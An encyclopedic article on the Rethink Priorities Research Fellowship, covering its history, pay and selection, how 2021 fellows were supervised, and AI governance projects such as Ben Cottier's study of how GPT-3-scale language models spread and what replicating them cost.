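# The Rethink Priorities Research Fellowship and its AI governance fellows

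## What the fellowship was and how fellows were chosen

The Rethink Priorities Research Fellowship was a paid, temporary post for people who wanted to try research, usually early in their careers. Rethink Priorities (RP), a research organisation whose staff work remotely, hosted its first group in the summer of 2021 and called most of them Visiting Fellows. From 2022 the title was Research Fellow and the post lasted three to five months. By then the subjects included AI governance, the study and shaping of laws, policies and norms for developing and using AI.

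Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities (RP) in 2018. Rethink Priorities (2023) described itself as a mixture of consultancy, research institute, think tank and incubator. It worked on animal welfare, global health and development, AI, and other threats to humanity's long-term future, and it ran surveys for groups that care about those problems. In their consultancy work, RP's researchers try to answer funders' questions about where their money would do the most good. By 2023 the global health team had finished 23 commissioned reports, on subjects such as hypertension and weather forecasting. Most were for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Across the whole organisation, Rethink Priorities (2022) counted about 60 pieces of research that year, roughly a third of them done as consultancy.

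RP belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good with given resources. In a public Q&A in November 2021, RP staff said that almost all their hires came from the movement, and guessed that only 2% to 5% of that year's funding came from outside it. Some effective altruists are also longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The Global Priorities Institute's *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* states the stronger view that the most cost-effective ways to do good are those that influence the very far future, thousands or even millions of years from now. RP's work on AI came late and grew out of this longtermist side of the movement. In 2020, staff spent 72% of their time on animal welfare and 8% on longtermism, according to Rethink Priorities (2020).

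### The first cohort

In 2020 Rethink Priorities (RP) received over 350 applications for a research role and, by its own account, turned away many talented people because it could not pay them. That December it was looking for another $403,000 to $414,000 for longtermist work, to cover existing salaries and start an intern programme. The programme would let RP try out and train new researchers, some of whom could then go on to jobs at RP or elsewhere in the movement.

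RP also wanted its own staff to practise managing people. A year later, it said management was probably the tightest limit on its growth after funding. Michael Aird, a researcher on the longtermism team, recalled management practice as one of the main motives for the programme, though he said this was partly guesswork.

Rethink Priorities received nearly 665 applications for the summer of 2021 and took 11 people, nine as Visiting Fellows and two as interns. They worked between June and September across all departments, including farmed and wild animal welfare, longtermism, operations research, and surveys of the effective altruism movement.

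Eleven places for 665 applications is an acceptance rate of about 1.7%. This covers the whole organisation. RP gave no breakdown by department, so the rate for any one team could have been quite different. The 2021 cohort also had no AI governance track, and someone interested in AI could at most have joined the longtermism team, so the figure should not be quoted as the acceptance rate of an AI governance fellowship.

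Staff later said that RP "doubled in size for 3 months" that summer. RP already had 16 staff in November 2020, so 11 newcomers would not have doubled its total staff. The claim fits better if it refers only to researchers, since RP had the equivalent of about 12 full-time researchers in the spring of 2021.

### The AI governance track

RP first advertised a fellowship in AI governance in the autumn after that cohort left. In October 2021 Linch Zhang, a researcher on the longtermism team, announced four openings in *Work with me researching longtermist topics at Rethink Priorities!* (2021). Two were in AI governance and strategy, one for a Researcher and one for a Fellow, and applications closed on 24 October. The next month RP confirmed that it had launched an AI governance fellowship for January to March 2022, timed for the southern hemisphere's summer. It had not yet decided whether to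 run anything during the northern summer. The track therefore predates the much larger hiring round of spring 2022.

Zhang's list of drawbacks for applicants that October included having no senior longtermist researchers and less freedom to choose one's own questions than in academia. Zhang partly took back the second point after applications closed, having since spent some time brainstorming odd ideas with the managers' full support. The advantages Zhang listed were remote work, good mentorship and "a direct line to decision-makers".

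Rethink Priorities (2022) took 13 fellows in 2022 across all its teams, including animal welfare. RP's account of the year's hiring does not include the number of fellows on each team or the number of people who applied.

### What RP offered in 2022

In spring 2022, Rethink Priorities (2022) advertised fellowships in AI governance and strategy, general longtermism, and animal welfare, with a deadline of 17 April. The AI team aimed to work out how the development and deployment of AI might go, and what grantmakers, policymakers and others should do to reduce extreme risks. Its fellows would lead or collaborate on research projects, "just as our Researchers do", while finding out whether the work suited them. Rethink Priorities described the animal welfare fellowship as a time to build skills alongside experienced researchers, so on paper at least, AI governance fellows had more independence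 from the start.

RP said the AI fellowship was a good fit for early-career researchers who wanted to explore research roles in the field, and for researchers thinking of moving into it from elsewhere. It added that these descriptions were mostly nice-to-haves, and that people with little experience of research or the topic could still be excellent candidates.

The advertised salary was $63,000 to $67,000. The advertisement gave no pay period, but the rate was almost certainly annual, because the permanent Research Assistant post listed beside it had the same salary band. A full-time fellow would then have earned between about $15,750, for three months at the bottom of the band, and about $27,900, for five months at the top. RP could hire in most countries and let staff choose their own hours, usually anything above 20 a week. Staff could also spend up to a tenth of their time on professional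 development or their own projects. Fellows also had unlimited time off, at least under the policy RP described in late 2021.

Fellows were one of three kinds of researcher that RP wanted that spring.

| | Research Fellow | Research Assistant | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three to five months | Permanent | Permanent |
| Pay band | $63,000 to $67,000 | $63,000 to $67,000 on most teams | $72,000 to $115,000 |
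| Main work | Leading or joining research projects | Supporting a team's researchers | Conducting and leading research |
| Open in AI governance, spring 2022 | Yes | Yes | No |

Fellows and assistants were paid the same, but the fellowship offered more independence and less security. A fellow ran a project and could put it on a CV, but would be looking for work again within five months. An assistant had a permanent job, spent mostly on other people's research, with room for their own interests on some teams. The fellowship looks like the riskier choice for someone leaving a career elsewhere, though it was also the better test, because fellows did the work of a Researcher. Anyone already able to lead research would have preferred the Researcher post for its pay and permanence. A Researcher post in AI governance had been open in October 2021, but the spring advertisement listed Researcher posts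 only in animal welfare and in RP's own operations.

Fellowships appealed to RP because several months of watching someone do research will show more about their ability than any test task, and if it goes badly the contract ends. How much that is worth depends on how valuable a good researcher is. Zhang roughly estimated that a year of an RP researcher's work improved funders' decisions by about $1 million to $2 million, but called the estimate "very not robust", and Aird disputed parts of the reasoning. Even if the estimate is five times too high, a few months of a fellow's salary is a modest price for finding one more person who can do the job.

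Besides a salary, each fellow requires staff attention. In late 2021, RP advised other organisations that a manager must draft a work plan before the fellow arrives, prepare a fallback in case a project stalls, and hold regular meetings. The operations team has to hire, onboard and offboard each person, sometimes through a separate company that acts as the legal employer in the fellow's country. This work repeats for every cohort of fellows, whereas a permanent assistant needs onboarding only once and then makes existing researchers more productive. In November 2021, RP was already considering permanent assistants "in addition to, or in replacement of" the summer fellowships, and in 2022 it advertised both.

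### How RP selected people

RP described its selection in scattered remarks about particular rounds, most of them about researchers in general. The clearest evidence about the 2021 cohort is that candidates sat a blinded assessment, in which the markers did not know whose answers they were reading. By Zhang's account, the longtermism team wanted to start working on biosecurity, the prevention of engineered and natural pandemics, and Zhang hoped to recruit an intern with the right background. Zhang asked promising people to apply and lined up co-advisers at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Some of the assessment questions should also have been easier for biologists. But the strongest candidates had neither the training nor much interest in the subject, and the plan failed. Blind marking seems to have constrained whom the team could take, even when a researcher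 wanted someone with a particular background.

For the October 2021 round, which included the first AI governance fellowship, the initial application took two hours or less. A substantial fraction of applicants dropped out at each later stage. Zhang refused private calls with candidates about the job because a stray remark might reveal the hiring criteria to people who happened to be in the right network. One of Zhang's colleagues thought such calls were a poor use of time, because a candidate who found a half-hour call worthwhile might as well spend that time on the application and learn about the job from it.

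RP also used paid work trials, and by November 2021 it had moved them earlier in the process to make applying less of a financial strain. It said it cared little about formal degrees if people had the skills. Its staff warned candidates against building a multi-year plan around getting hired there, because competition was stiff and the process was "far from perfect" and might miss even very good researchers. In 2021, there was one place for every 60 applications.

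The general careers page of Rethink Priorities (RP), as it stood in June 2026, gives the fullest description of the hiring steps. Applications usually stay open for about three weeks, and the process then takes around six more. It typically starts with an application form, followed by interviews and paid assessment tasks, though the details depend on the post. RP asks applicants to leave out photographs and personal details such as age or marital status. Its own employees go through the same blind evaluation when they apply for a new role. Salaries follow a formula and are not negotiable. Most rejected candidates get no individual feedback, though finalists for some roles can ask for it. Fellows in 2022 probably went through something similar, since much of this matches what staff were saying in 2021, but the page is not about fellows and their steps may have differed.

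### After 2022

At the end of 2022 RP planned to continue the programme "or otherwise provide a valuable entry-level EA position", and thought it might offer more places. There is no sign that it did. In its 2023 review RP said it had hosted 23 visiting fellows. The two known cohorts add up to 24 people, or 22 without the two interns of 2021, so there could hardly have been a third. RP's careers page in June 2026 listed researchers, operations staff and entrepreneurs among its types of role, but did not mention fellows. When RP set out to build a new AI team in early 2026, it advertised for someone to run it, at $120,000 to $200,000 a year (*AI Strategy Team Lead*).

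No public record has been found of RP running its own cohort between 2023 and 2026, but a small one could have gone largely unnoticed, so this doesn't prove that the programme ended. Organisations close to RP did continue to run fellowships, which are easy to confuse with RP's own. The Existential Risk Alliance, for example, ran a summer fellowship under RP's fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity provides a project's legal and financial home. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that RP's AI governance team became in 2023, also recruited its own fellows, and On Think Tanks carried its advertisement for ten paid three-month places.

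## How fellows were supervised and what they found difficult

Rethink Priorities had two aims for its 2021 programme, and both depended on its managers' time. It wanted fellows to find out which roles suited them and become stronger candidates for jobs in effective altruism, with career advice and new contacts along the way. It also wanted its own staff to become better managers by mentoring the fellows. Many programmes share the first aim. Aird (2021), in *Quick notes on what I mean by "research training programs"*, used that term for any internship or summer fellowship that helps people test their fit for research and build their research skills.

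RP's two aims fit together in principle, since fellows need managers and researchers learning to manage need people to practise with. But new managers are slow and make mistakes, which take time from a fellow who is only there for three months. Two weeks lost to a badly chosen topic is about 15% of the stay. The aims also favour different sizes of programme. Aird recalled that the wish to give researchers practice had been an argument for a large programme with one-to-one management. Fellows would probably have done better in a smaller programme where only the most experienced people managed them.

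Dominika Krupocin, who worked on staffing and culture at RP, warned other organisations that hosting a fellow takes a lot of time. Managers have to plan the work, explain tasks, discuss ways of reaching a goal, give feedback and help the fellow get to know colleagues. The longtermism team had little time for this. In November 2021 RP listed two researchers on it, Aird and Zhang. Aird was also working at the Future of Humanity Institute and helping to run a grantmaking fund. In that month's Q&A he wrote that his main tasks were going slowly even though he worked part of every weekend, and one of his resolutions was to assume that management would take more time than expected.

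By mid-2022, Rethink Priorities (RP) had promoted six staff to manager and hired five managers externally (Rethink Priorities, 2022). That is encouraging, but RP did not say how many of the six had supervised a fellow, and an organisation growing that fast would have promoted some of its researchers anyway.

### Supervision by milestones

*Reflection on my time as a Visiting Fellow at Rethink Priorities this summer* (Vaintrob, 2021) gives the best description of the supervision. Lizka Vaintrob was one of two interns Zhang managed that summer. She had just finished a degree in mathematics and comparative literature and had little work experience outside education. At university she had put off big papers until the last moment and become good at drafting 15 pages overnight, and she describes how Zhang got her to work differently.

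Zhang began by helping her break a project into small steps, which she called milestones. A milestone might be doing three hours of reading on a subject, contacting a particular person, or writing a long, rough list of ideas and sharing it for comment. They set a deadline for each step. If she fell behind, Zhang helped her work out why and decide what to do next. She had expected accountability to mean feeling guilty about being late, and was surprised and "extremely happy" that it didn't.

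None of these steps requires the research to go well. Anyone can read for three hours, and it is obvious afterwards whether they did, so a missed deadline shows up within days instead of at the end of the summer. Sharing a rough list early also gives the manager a chance to spot a bad idea before the fellow has spent a month on it. But someone has to devise the steps and keep revising them, and a busy manager will be tempted to skip that work.

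Vaintrob believed that the managers had taken a management course, though she couldn't tell how much difference it had made. At least some of them had, since Aird wrote in *Collection of collections of resources relevant to (research) management, mentorship, training, etc* that he and several colleagues had trained with the Management Center, which teaches managers at nonprofits. He found the training "fairly useful (though with some flaws)".

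A second fellow from the longtermism team, Tom, replied to Vaintrob with his own account. He was almost certainly Tom Barnes. Tom had finished a degree in philosophy, politics and economics that June, and Barnes's staff biography at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, lists the same degree followed by an internship at RP. Tom's manager was "Michael", presumably Aird, the only Michael on the team. Tom's topics included democracy and AI governance, so at least one fellow was working on AI governance before RP had a fellowship in it.

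Barnes arrived with very little research experience. He said he had learned to approach experts, to give and receive feedback, and to practise what effective altruists call reasoning transparency, which means showing readers how confident you are in a claim and why. He distinguished between understanding these skills and applying them. He thought RP had helped him substantially to understand them and had set him on the path to applying them.

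This is roughly what one would expect from how RP taught reasoning transparency. Aird said in the Q&A that RP usually gave people an essay on the subject and hoped they absorbed it, then gave them a lot of feedback when they hadn't, and repeated the process. He called this "kinda crappy" and wanted someone to produce better training. Without it, a fellow's progress depended heavily on how many drafts their manager had time to read.

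### What fellows found difficult

Vaintrob thought she might have had too much freedom. She spent too long choosing and narrowing her topics, and some of her exploratory reading, for example on whether conflict between great powers could cause human extinction, led to nothing she could publish. She didn't entirely regret it, because she had learned a lot. She said that by that autumn RP had more concrete projects ready to pick up, and that she could have limited the problem herself by noticing it sooner. It would also have helped to ask early in a project whether a perfect answer to the question would change anyone's decisions, as one of RP's researchers suggested in the Q&A.

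Milestones help fellows get through a project once they have one, but they don't help much with choosing a good topic, which is hard to divide into three-hour pieces. A short list of projects that the manager has already thought through seems to be the better solution, although it takes more of the manager's time before the fellow arrives.

Barnes found working remotely the hardest part. He had underestimated the difficulty and advised others to take it seriously. He suggested finding people to work beside, moving to a city where RP had staff, or using Focusmate, a website that pairs people up to work over video. All of these leave the fellow to solve the problem, and moving city for a three-month job is a lot to ask. Zhang listed remote work as both a pro and a con of RP. He missed chatting with colleagues in person but, when someone proposed an office, replied that he valued having no commute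 more. An established researcher can accept that trade-off more easily than a new graduate who doesn't yet know anyone. Time zones can make remote work harder, and Krupocin advised organisations with mostly American staff to consider whether a fellow in Australia could easily reach a manager.

Barnes also felt out of his depth among colleagues he found brilliant and hard-working. The feeling was strongest at the start, but he never fully got over it. He said staff were very willing to help with this, and Aird often pointed new colleagues to reading on impostor syndrome. Knowing how the managers saw the fellows might have helped too. Zhang wrote a few months later that both of his interns were probably noticeably better at mathematics than he was.

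Both fellows had trouble with tasks they had started to dread and avoid, which people in the movement call "ugh fields". Vaintrob got better at telling Zhang as soon as she felt guilty or unhappy about a project, and found that this helped a lot. Barnes was at times overwhelmed by work while also facing difficult personal circumstances, and credited Aird's understanding with easing the guilt. In both cases the remedy was to tell the manager early, which only works if the fellow trusts the manager. Someone who is avoiding a task may well avoid discussing it too.

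The complaint that was easiest to fix was about slow computers. Vaintrob advised replacing or upgrading a slow computer as soon as possible, and Barnes agreed. Peter Wildeford replied that RP would pay up to $2,000 towards an upgrade and that staff who stayed for more than a year could keep the machine. He conceded that this might not suit fellows, who would leave long before then. Another reply suggested sending every intern a mid-range Chromebook and a very good headset at the start and letting them keep both. Most of RP's work was writing in shared documents, searching the web and talking on video calls, so a cheap laptop would do for nearly everyone, though some projects on the survey team needed more computing power. Neither reply committed RP to changing its policy.

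### The exit surveys

RP surveyed fellows, interns and managers at the end of the summer. It reported that the fellows and interns had positive experiences overall, as did "the vast majority" of managers, but it published no scores and did not say how many people responded. The cohort had 11 people, so RP could easily have described their experiences as positive overall even if two of them, nearly a fifth, were unhappy.

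During the programme, fellows and interns asked for better onboarding, regular check-ins and more chances to exchange knowledge. RP responded to the last request by organising seven workshops and presentations before the end of the summer. In the exit survey, they asked for more social events, more contact between teams, and more help with outside networking and career choices. The request for networking help is a little surprising, because Vaintrob said that RP had actively introduced her to people and that the number she could turn to for help had grown from about 10 to about 25.

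The request for regular check-ins is also hard to reconcile with the attention Zhang gave her. Fellows may have meant check-ins with the operations staff who ran the programme. If they meant check-ins with their own managers, that would mean supervision was less consistent elsewhere in RP than on the longtermism team.

Managers wanted training and written guidelines for themselves. They also recommended that anyone thinking of hosting a fellow first consider how much supervision they could reasonably provide, which suggests that some had taken on more than they could handle. They asked RP to define the programme's goals clearly and specify how much emphasis to put on each. Evidently RP had not told them what to do when a fellow's needs conflicted with their own development as managers.

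RP ran these surveys only at the end, so they could not measure change. One staff member proposed asking fellows, both at the start and at the end, how clear they were about their career plans, and perhaps asking managers to rate their own skills at the same points. Rethink Priorities (2021) planned to continue the programme but said it might take fewer people.

### Less favourable accounts

The evidence so far is an employer's summary of its own surveys and accounts volunteered by two fellows, both from the same small team. Vaintrob called hers "quite personal and one-sided" and said that few downsides had come to mind. She added that the summer might have biased her more subtly, because it had changed her preferences, perhaps into those of someone who likes working at RP. She wrote her account while RP was hiring, and Zhang added a link to it in his recruitment post. Nobody had pressed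 her to write it, though Zhang and others knew she was doing so. Barnes said he had spoken to no one at RP before writing his. I would trust both on what they found hard, since they had no obvious reason to exaggerate it, but I would be more careful about assuming that other fellows had managers as good as theirs.

No critical account by a 2021 fellow seems to be public. The frankest list of drawbacks came from Zhang, who was trying to recruit people at the time. In *Work with me researching longtermist topics at Rethink Priorities!* he warned that RP had little interest in academic publishing and that its style of research was not well suited to revolutionary discoveries. A colleague objected that some staff did publish, and that RP allowed useful kinds of work that academia would not reward. Even so, staff estimated that RP published under 10% of its projects academically, which could be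 a drawback for a fellow hoping to do a doctorate. Zhang also listed the lack of senior longtermist researchers, which probably affected fellows most, because their supervisors were fairly new to the work themselves.

On Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers anonymously, a research assistant gave RP full marks in *Superb company culture and work-life balance* (2022) but complained of limited publication routes and little say in choosing projects. In *Good benefits and good employer but management struggles to handle conflict* (2025), a senior researcher praised managers as flexible and forgiving but said they struggled to give negative feedback. A single review written four years after the first cohort left is weak evidence about that cohort, but this one describes a plausible weakness in the kind of management that Barnes and Vaintrob liked. Fellows testing their fit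 for research need to hear when their work isn't good enough, and a kind manager may put off telling them.

### Where the 2021 fellows went

RP said that several of the cohort went straight into jobs at Founders Pledge, the Centre for Effective Altruism and RP itself, while others continued their studies. Vaintrob joined the events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism and later ran its newsletter and the non-engineering side of its online forum. She is now a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. Barnes became a researcher at Founders Pledge and in 2024 went on secondment to the UK government as an AI policy expert.

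The person RP hired from the cohort was probably Michael St. Jules, who joined its animal welfare team that year after an internship there. He already had two master's degrees, experience as a machine learning engineer and animal welfare internships at two other organisations, so it is hard to credit RP's programme with much of his success. Barnes started at Founders Pledge in September 2021, the month the programme ended, so he probably had the offer before he finished at RP. The fellowship may have helped him as much through his CV or the people he met as through what he learned. RP did not publish a list of where all 11 went.

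## What the AI governance fellows worked on

The clearest example of research by an AI governance fellow is Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which studies how these models spread from one developer to others. Cottier, a Research Fellow on RP's AI Governance and Strategy (AIGS) team, did most of the work during the fellowship and published it in December 2022 as a series of posts backed by a database. He thanked 27 people for their comments, including Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. A temporary researcher working alone would have struggled to find that many informed readers.

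### How language models spread

Cottier used "diffusion" to mean one developer acquiring something another had already made, such as a trained model, dataset, algorithm or code. Someone might publish it, leak it, steal it or rebuild it from scratch. He avoided "proliferation" because it suggested too close a comparison with nuclear weapons. His main concern was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

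Diffusion could make such AI more dangerous. Shared discoveries speed up the leading developer, since no single team finds everything first, and close rivals give it a reason to cut corners on safety. The more people have a powerful system, the more likely one of them is to misuse it or lose control of it. But outsiders who get hold of a model can scrutinise its developer and do their own safety research. Cottier did not claim to know how these effects balance out, but his best guess was that, under the publication habits of 2022, diffusion mostly sped up progress in capabilities, because more people worked on those than on safety. He wanted developers to work out what was safe to share, and did not think stopping all diffusion would be the best strategy even if it were possible.

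He studied all this through GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. OpenAI let people use the model over the internet but kept the weights private, so anyone who wanted their own copy had to build one. Cottier searched an existing database for other models trained to predict text with at least 10^23 arithmetic operations, about a third of what GPT-3 needed. He left out designs that use only part of the network at a time, and asked researchers about any models he had missed. By September 2022 he had found 13 that qualified, including GPT-3. He examined nine models in detail, including two that fell short of his criteria, which was sensible because failed attempts show what is difficult.

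Cottier counted a model as a replication of GPT-3 if it was trained from scratch with the same architecture and performed within 2% of GPT-3 on the same benchmarks. He called the 2% threshold somewhat arbitrary, but it mattered because Meta's OPT-175B scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks and so only just qualified. He had chosen 2% partly because Meta's researchers described their model as "comparable to GPT-3" in *OPT* (2022). This is a little circular, since the developers' description of OPT-175B helped set the standard it met.

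### Seven months and 23 months

DeepMind, then Google's sister company, was the first to build a better model than GPT-3. It finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, but published nothing about the model for another year. An open replication took 23 months, until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. The release was not fully open, because researchers had to apply for the weights, but Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of them could get approval.

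The seven months DeepMind took to catch up with GPT-3 are a poor guide to how fast competitors usually catch up. DeepMind had already begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, and Cottier considered its speed unusual. Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3. A former Google engineer told Cottier that labs like Google clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, but might not have made it a priority.

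Developers with less money had more trouble replicating GPT-3. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to do so with free computing power from a cloud company, but its 20-billion-parameter model performed significantly worse than GPT-3. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or in-house government lab had replicated GPT-3 on its own.

He also estimated what the original and Meta's version had cost. The ranges in the table are his 90% confidence intervals.

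| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5 million to $33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15 million to $130 million) | $6 million ($4 million to $10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

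On the central estimates, the cost of the final run fell by a factor of seven in two years. The fall could be as small as twofold or as large as 22-fold if the true costs lay at opposite ends of their intervals. The team sizes are also rough estimates. Cottier counted people from the papers' contribution lists and generally allowed an error of 50% either way, so the ranges for the two team sizes overlap.

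Newer chips explain most of the fall in cost. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 chips and Meta used the later A100. The two cost about the same to rent from Google when Cottier checked, but the A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second, compared with 125 trillion for the V100. It also has up to two and a half times the memory, so a large model fits on fewer chips. Cottier thought the A100 could be up to six times as efficient overall.

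Meta also seems to have kept its chips busier. In reply to a reader, Cottier said that OpenAI had reportedly reached only 21% of its chips' theoretical speed and Meta 47%, and that he should have mentioned this in the report. Those percentages imply about 26 trillion useful operations a second from each of OpenAI's chips and 147 trillion from each of Meta's, or 5.6 times as many. At equal rental prices, that accounts for most of a sevenfold saving. Multiplying this by the benefit of the extra memory would count some of that benefit twice, because using fewer chips is probably one reason Meta could keep them busy. Cottier warned that he didn't know whether different teams measured this percentage the same way.

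### Who could afford to copy GPT-3

By the time the study came out, there was a cheaper way to match GPT-3. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers had published new formulas for how a model's performance depends on its size and the amount of text it learns from. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. Cottier used one of these formulas to find the cheapest model that should predict text equally well. It would have 15 billion parameters and train on 1.17 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.05 × 10^23 operations, a third as many. He estimated that training it on rented hardware would cost $960,000 (90% interval $380,000 to $2.6 million), though he had spent less time on this estimate than on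 the others.

A developer also needs people who know how to train a model of this size, and Cottier built a simple model of how far skill can substitute for money:

Q = (B × U) / (P × K × D)

Here Q is the number of operations in the final run, B is the budget and P is the on-demand rental price per operation. U is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the team achieves. K is the project's total computing divided by that of the final run, so it rises with every failed attempt. D is the fraction of the rental price that the team pays. Skilled teams have a high U and a low K. They also tend to have a low D, because they tend to work at rich companies that own their hardware.

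With the original GPT-3 recipe, a team with $1 million would have to reach 50% of theoretical speed, use half of its computing for the final run, and own its chips. Cottier thought only the top labs could do that. With $10 million, a team could succeed with 30% of theoretical speed, use only a fifth of its computing for the final run, and rent chips at an ordinary discount. He thought four people with two years of relevant experience between them could manage this, though they would need a sponsor for the $10 million. He was 70% confident in these conclusions and said the model was too simple in several ways. For example, U does not seem to rise linearly with a team's experience.

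In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a post in the series, Cottier concluded that the difficulty of getting enough computing power had slowed the spread of models like GPT-3 more than anything else. He expected this to remain true until transformative AI arrived, so limiting access to chips looked like a promising way to reduce the harm.

Cottier also thought that publicity mattered as much as publication. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 had sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. A DeepMind researcher told him that the lab had already started but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". One reader argued that this acceleration mattered more than the time others took to catch up, because it shows what a developer could change by keeping quiet. That seems right, but the six-month estimate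 is one of the shakiest numbers in the study. Cottier could not tell whether the cause was inside knowledge, the published paper or the hype.

### How the diffusion study held up

Readers soon objected that OPT-175B was much worse than GPT-3 in practice, even if its benchmark scores were similar. One acknowledged that people might be unfairly comparing it with the 2022 version of GPT-3, which was very different from the 2020 version. Cottier did not think this explained much, because Meta's main comparisons seemed to use the 2020 results. In January 2023 he added a note saying that OPT-175B was very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. He said that if he were starting again, he probably would not call it a successful replication. He had delayed publishing the report for a few months while revising it and had missed some of the new evidence.

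If OPT-175B doesn't count, 23 months is only a minimum, since nobody else had openly replicated GPT-3 by then. The next candidate was GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University announced in August 2022. Cottier thought it was probably better than GPT-3, but he had spent only about two hours on it, and at 130 billion parameters it didn't meet his strict definition of a replication. The cost comparison is also weaker, because Meta's $1.7 million bought a worse model. The point about chips still holds, since they would have made an equally good model cheaper too.

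Cottier also changed his mind about deployment, or running a finished model for its users. He had estimated that the computing for even a very large deployment would cost only about 20% as much as the computing to develop the model, with a 90% interval of 10% to 68%. In February 2023 he wrote that, for the most commercially successful models, deployment used much more computing than development. By then he had seen figures from Facebook, which used 70% of its AI power capacity to run models and 30% for training and experiments. Google had used about three-fifths of its machine learning energy to run models. Those ratios, roughly 2.3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, are well above his original interval, although they cover all kinds of AI and measure electricity instead of computing.

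He still recommended that policymakers focus on development. A developer has to pay for most of a training run before getting anything useful, whereas a company can start deploying a model on a small scale and grow. This is a good reason to think training is the bigger barrier for newcomers, regardless of which costs more in total.

Another reader asked whether GPT-3 was an unusual case, since developers with far fewer resources had quickly matched DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion, one of the rival image models, took about a sixth of the computing that GPT-3 did and used chips about six times as efficient, so training it would have been about 36 times cheaper. He guessed that if his cases did not generalise at all, his probabilities for the broader claims would change by 20 percentage points on average. The image models fit his view that cost controls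 the speed of diffusion, but they also show that seven or 23 months can't be assumed to be the normal delay for AI in general.

The gap of nearly two years that Cottier measured is clearly out of date. Epoch AI, the research group he joined after RP, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best models by about three months on average. The two figures measure different things, because Epoch compared overall benchmark performance and did not look for copies of one particular model.

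### The survey of intermediate goals

Max Räuker and Michael Aird surveyed people in the field for the AIGS team about which intermediate goals they thought others should aim for. Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey, and Muehlhauser helped develop it. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023) defines an intermediate goal as one that is more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. In global health, an example would be developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines.

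In October and November 2022, the team sent the survey to 229 people it believed knew about longtermist AI governance and received 107 responses (47%). Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible goals and suggested other goals. They also described their "theory of victory", a high-level plan for how humanity could get through the development of transformative AI with good results, and estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI.

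These were the opinions of one fairly small community. A funder could learn from them which goals had broad support and which divided people, but agreement among longtermists is weak evidence that a goal is worth pursuing. One critic made a similar point in an online discussion of AI strategy research. The critic thought surveys were useful for letting people know what others believed, but that the way to find valuable goals was to reason backwards from the desired outcome, look hard for flaws in each idea, and gather information on the available options.

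The same critic doubted that full-time strategy researchers usually produce more than they would by writing in a few spare evenings. Cottier's study is a partial counterexample, since few people would price chips and write to developers about nine models in their spare time. But readers needed only a few short comments to show that his main example of a replication was doubtful.

Aird saw the survey as an overview for people who already knew the basics. Two training programmes put it on their reading lists, and one newcomer to AI governance found the list of goals valuable. But it went out of date quickly. In the discussion on Rethink Priorities' announcement of the survey, Aird regretted that the team had run it before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. ChatGPT and later events had created new opportunities in policy, and he expected readers to notice some odd omissions.

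The results were also harder to access than Cottier's. At first, Rethink Priorities shared them only with people who asked, and Aird said he approved every request. The team later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because Aird had reassessed the risks and partly because the team had reached the limit on individual invitations. Readers still had to follow RP's policy on sharing the contents.

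The survey may not have been a fellow's work. Räuker was a Research Fellow from February to May 2022, but on RP's general longtermism team. Linch Zhang, who led that team, wrote in *What Rethink Priorities General Longtermism Team Did in 2022* that Räuker left to work on AI governance after the fellowship. *Max Räuker*, a staff biography from his later employer LawAI, credits him with the survey at RP but gives no job title. He is not on Rethink Priorities' list of permanent staff hired in 2022, so he may have been on a second fellowship or a temporary contract. The survey was at least the work of a former fellow and a permanent staff member.

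### Policy proposals and smaller projects

Abi Olvera worked on a database of AI policies that the US government could adopt in the near or medium term. It was meant to record each proposal's expected effects and feasibility, and how the government could implement it. The database is close to the information-gathering that the survey's critic asked for, and is probably more useful to a government official than a list of favoured goals.

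In mid-2023 the AIGS team described the database as ongoing and Olvera as a contractor, affiliate and former Policy Fellow. Olvera may have started working on it as a fellow or afterwards. The team did not explain what a Policy Fellow did, and RP's 2022 advertisements used a different title, "Research Fellow".

During his fellowship, Räuker studied how people come to work on AI safety. In April 2022 he reviewed recruitment in the field and asked safety researchers and community organisers how to bring in more people. He found two ideas that seemed practical enough to pilot, but he then moved to AI governance, and by the end of the year nobody at RP was pursuing either of them. Zhang remained fairly excited about the work and offered to share the unpublished notes, while warning that they were slightly out of date.

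Other fellows on the general longtermism team investigated subjects such as using ultraviolet light to clean indoor air. They and a research assistant also completed 13 "speedruns", investigations of about ten hours each into possible projects. None of this was AI governance research, but it shows that RP gave some fellows much shorter assignments than Cottier's. The AIGS team also moved towards shorter projects in 2023.

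### Work that RP did not publish

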